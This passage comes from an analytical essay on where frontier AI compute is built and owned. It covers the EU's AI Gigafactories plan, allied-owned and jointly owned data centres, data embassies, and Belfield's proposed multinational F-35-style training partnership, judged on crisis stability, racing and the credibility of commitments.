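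Money is also a problem. The plan is worth about €30 billion, which America's largest technology companies spend on computing clusters in less than three weeks. Private investors are to provide at least €20 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that governments will not pay for construction but promise to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's share cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on a budget it has not yet agreed.

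Eighteen of the 27 EU member states have pledged a total of about €3 billion (Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*). Some bidders also doubt there will be enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews with industry experts who say few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimate that current demand is 30 per cent training and 70 per cent inference, but the rules require an even split.

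The sites won't be independent of the United States either. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware. The rules also let American cloud companies be major customers, and the services they run from the sites may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, supports the plan as a way to avoid relying solely on foreign suppliers. But if American companies become the main customers, the European-owned sites will do much the same work as American ones.

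A national project in the Czech Republic is moving faster. České Radiokomunikace, a telecommunications company, is already building a data centre near Prague and will open it whether or not the EU selects it (e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*). It wants to buy servers assembled in the Czech city of Pardubice, but their most advanced chips would almost certainly be American designs, and the company itself belongs to an investment fund listed in London. At Colossus's ratio of chips to power, even the smallest gigafactory would need about 112 MW.

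### Are allied-owned sites as stabilising?

The forum questioner thought that data centres built by allies might be about as stabilising as American ones, with more leverage for allies but less coordination. I think allied-built centres do better than American ones on two of the three tests and worse on the third.

Allied-owned sites are less likely to weaken crisis stability. China would gain little by destroying a cluster that serves Spanish businesses, and the same defence treaty covers it. The EU's plan also spreads its sites over at least seven countries, so destroying one large site would remove only a sixth of the minimum total. Silicon Continent criticises this kind of dispersal as wasteful, arguing that member states insist on their own sites because the EU budget, at about 1 per cent of the economy, is too small to share the profits of a single large one. Dispersal is wasteful,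 but it also makes the network harder to disable.

The effect on the arms race is probably small. While chips are scarce, Europe's 600,000 would come mostly from an American stock of roughly 14.5 million and reduce it by about 4 per cent. On the rough figures used earlier, that would shorten the American lead by less than a week. The new capacity is also unlikely to put much pressure on developers to cut back on safety. Negele and colleagues put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and in the racing model the leader's safety depends only on its closest rival.

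Allied ownership does worse than American ownership at making commitments credible. An ally that runs its own data centre learns nothing about what American companies are training, and it holds no American property that it could tax or shut down. Closing its own site would mainly hurt its own businesses.

An ally that owns its data centres has a different kind of leverage, because it has less to lose in a dispute. Suppose access to American AI is worth 100 to Japan and a cut-off would leave it with nothing. If Japan could get 40 from its own data centres and older models, it would lose only 60 and could hold out for better terms. Such a fallback might have helped during the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which affected particular models and not chips. But Washington could still refuse to license the next generation of chips, so this independence would weaken after a few years.

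Allied ownership also reduces security risks for the United States, because American developers are unlikely to keep their best model weights in data centres that allies own. These sites would be safer partly because allies would be hosting less important work.

### Joint ownership and data embassies

Several arrangements fall between American and allied ownership. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. French security rules bar any single non-European shareholder from owning more than 24 per cent of such a service. The ownership limit makes it much harder for Washington to demand data, but the French operators still need software updates from the American companies.

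The planned French-Emirati campus near Paris is jointly owned in a more ordinary sense. Its partners include the Emirati fund MGX, a French public investment bank, the French AI developer Mistral and Nvidia. Shared ownership could give an ally a seat on the board and access to records, which would help it check whether promises are kept. It would not make clear to outsiders who decides in a crisis unless the contract specified this.

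A data embassy is a data centre in one country that is protected by another country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first data embassy agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of vital government records in Luxembourg in case of a cyberattack or an invasion, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the site without permission. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend the idea to AI data centres and let foreign governments or companies operate them under foreign law.

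| Arrangement | Who runs it? | Can the host inspect it or shut it down? | Can Washington give the operator orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American site | American company | Yes | Yes |
| French-style joint service | French company | Yes | Not directly |
| Allied-owned site | Allied company | Yes | Only if it is under US jurisdiction |
| American data embassy | American company or government | Not without permission | Yes |

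An American data embassy would suit a company worried that host governments might demand its model weights. But it would remove most of the stabilising benefits that the forum questioner hoped for, because the host would give up its right to inspect the site or shut it down. The host could still cut the electricity, unless the agreement forbade that. China would also have good reason to call the site an American enclave, as the Fudan scholars did.

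### Belfield's partnership

Belfield proposes a much closer partnership, in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies would train frontier models together. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared costs and received levels of access that depended on what they paid.

He compares the partnership with purely private and purely national projects on seven properties. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

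He expects peace because secrets are harder to keep in a partnership. An American president might order a surprise attack with a national AI system, but would have to persuade or deceive several governments to do so with a shared one. The partners would also need to tell each other when a training run was starting, how much compute it would use and what the safety tests had found. They could share an edited version of this information with China.

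The main clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security. Belfield thinks spreading the clusters across countries would cost more, make theft easier and make it harder to prove that nobody was running a secret project. He cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. Allies would pay for compute on American soil, which is the opposite of what the forum question proposed.

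This could make monitoring much more useful, because allied staff would work where the most important runs happen and not only at foreign sites. If the remaining private and national projects later joined, as he hopes, few places would be left to hide a run.

Allies would have less power than that access suggests. Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions after informing or consulting the others, who could object or leave. He also describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. That would give allies a veto, but a government that insists on making the main decisions is unlikely to grant one. If Washington excluded its allies, they could threaten to build a rival project with Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian factories and Canadian or French electricity. Belfield considers this a distant second best, partly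 because Japan and South Korea depend on American protection.

He published the proposal in September 2024, before the 2025 polls showed falls in trust. Allies have since come to doubt his model too. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35, because Washington could ground Denmark's aircraft by withholding spare parts. Danish voters might be even less willing to help pay for a data centre in Texas than for F-35s.
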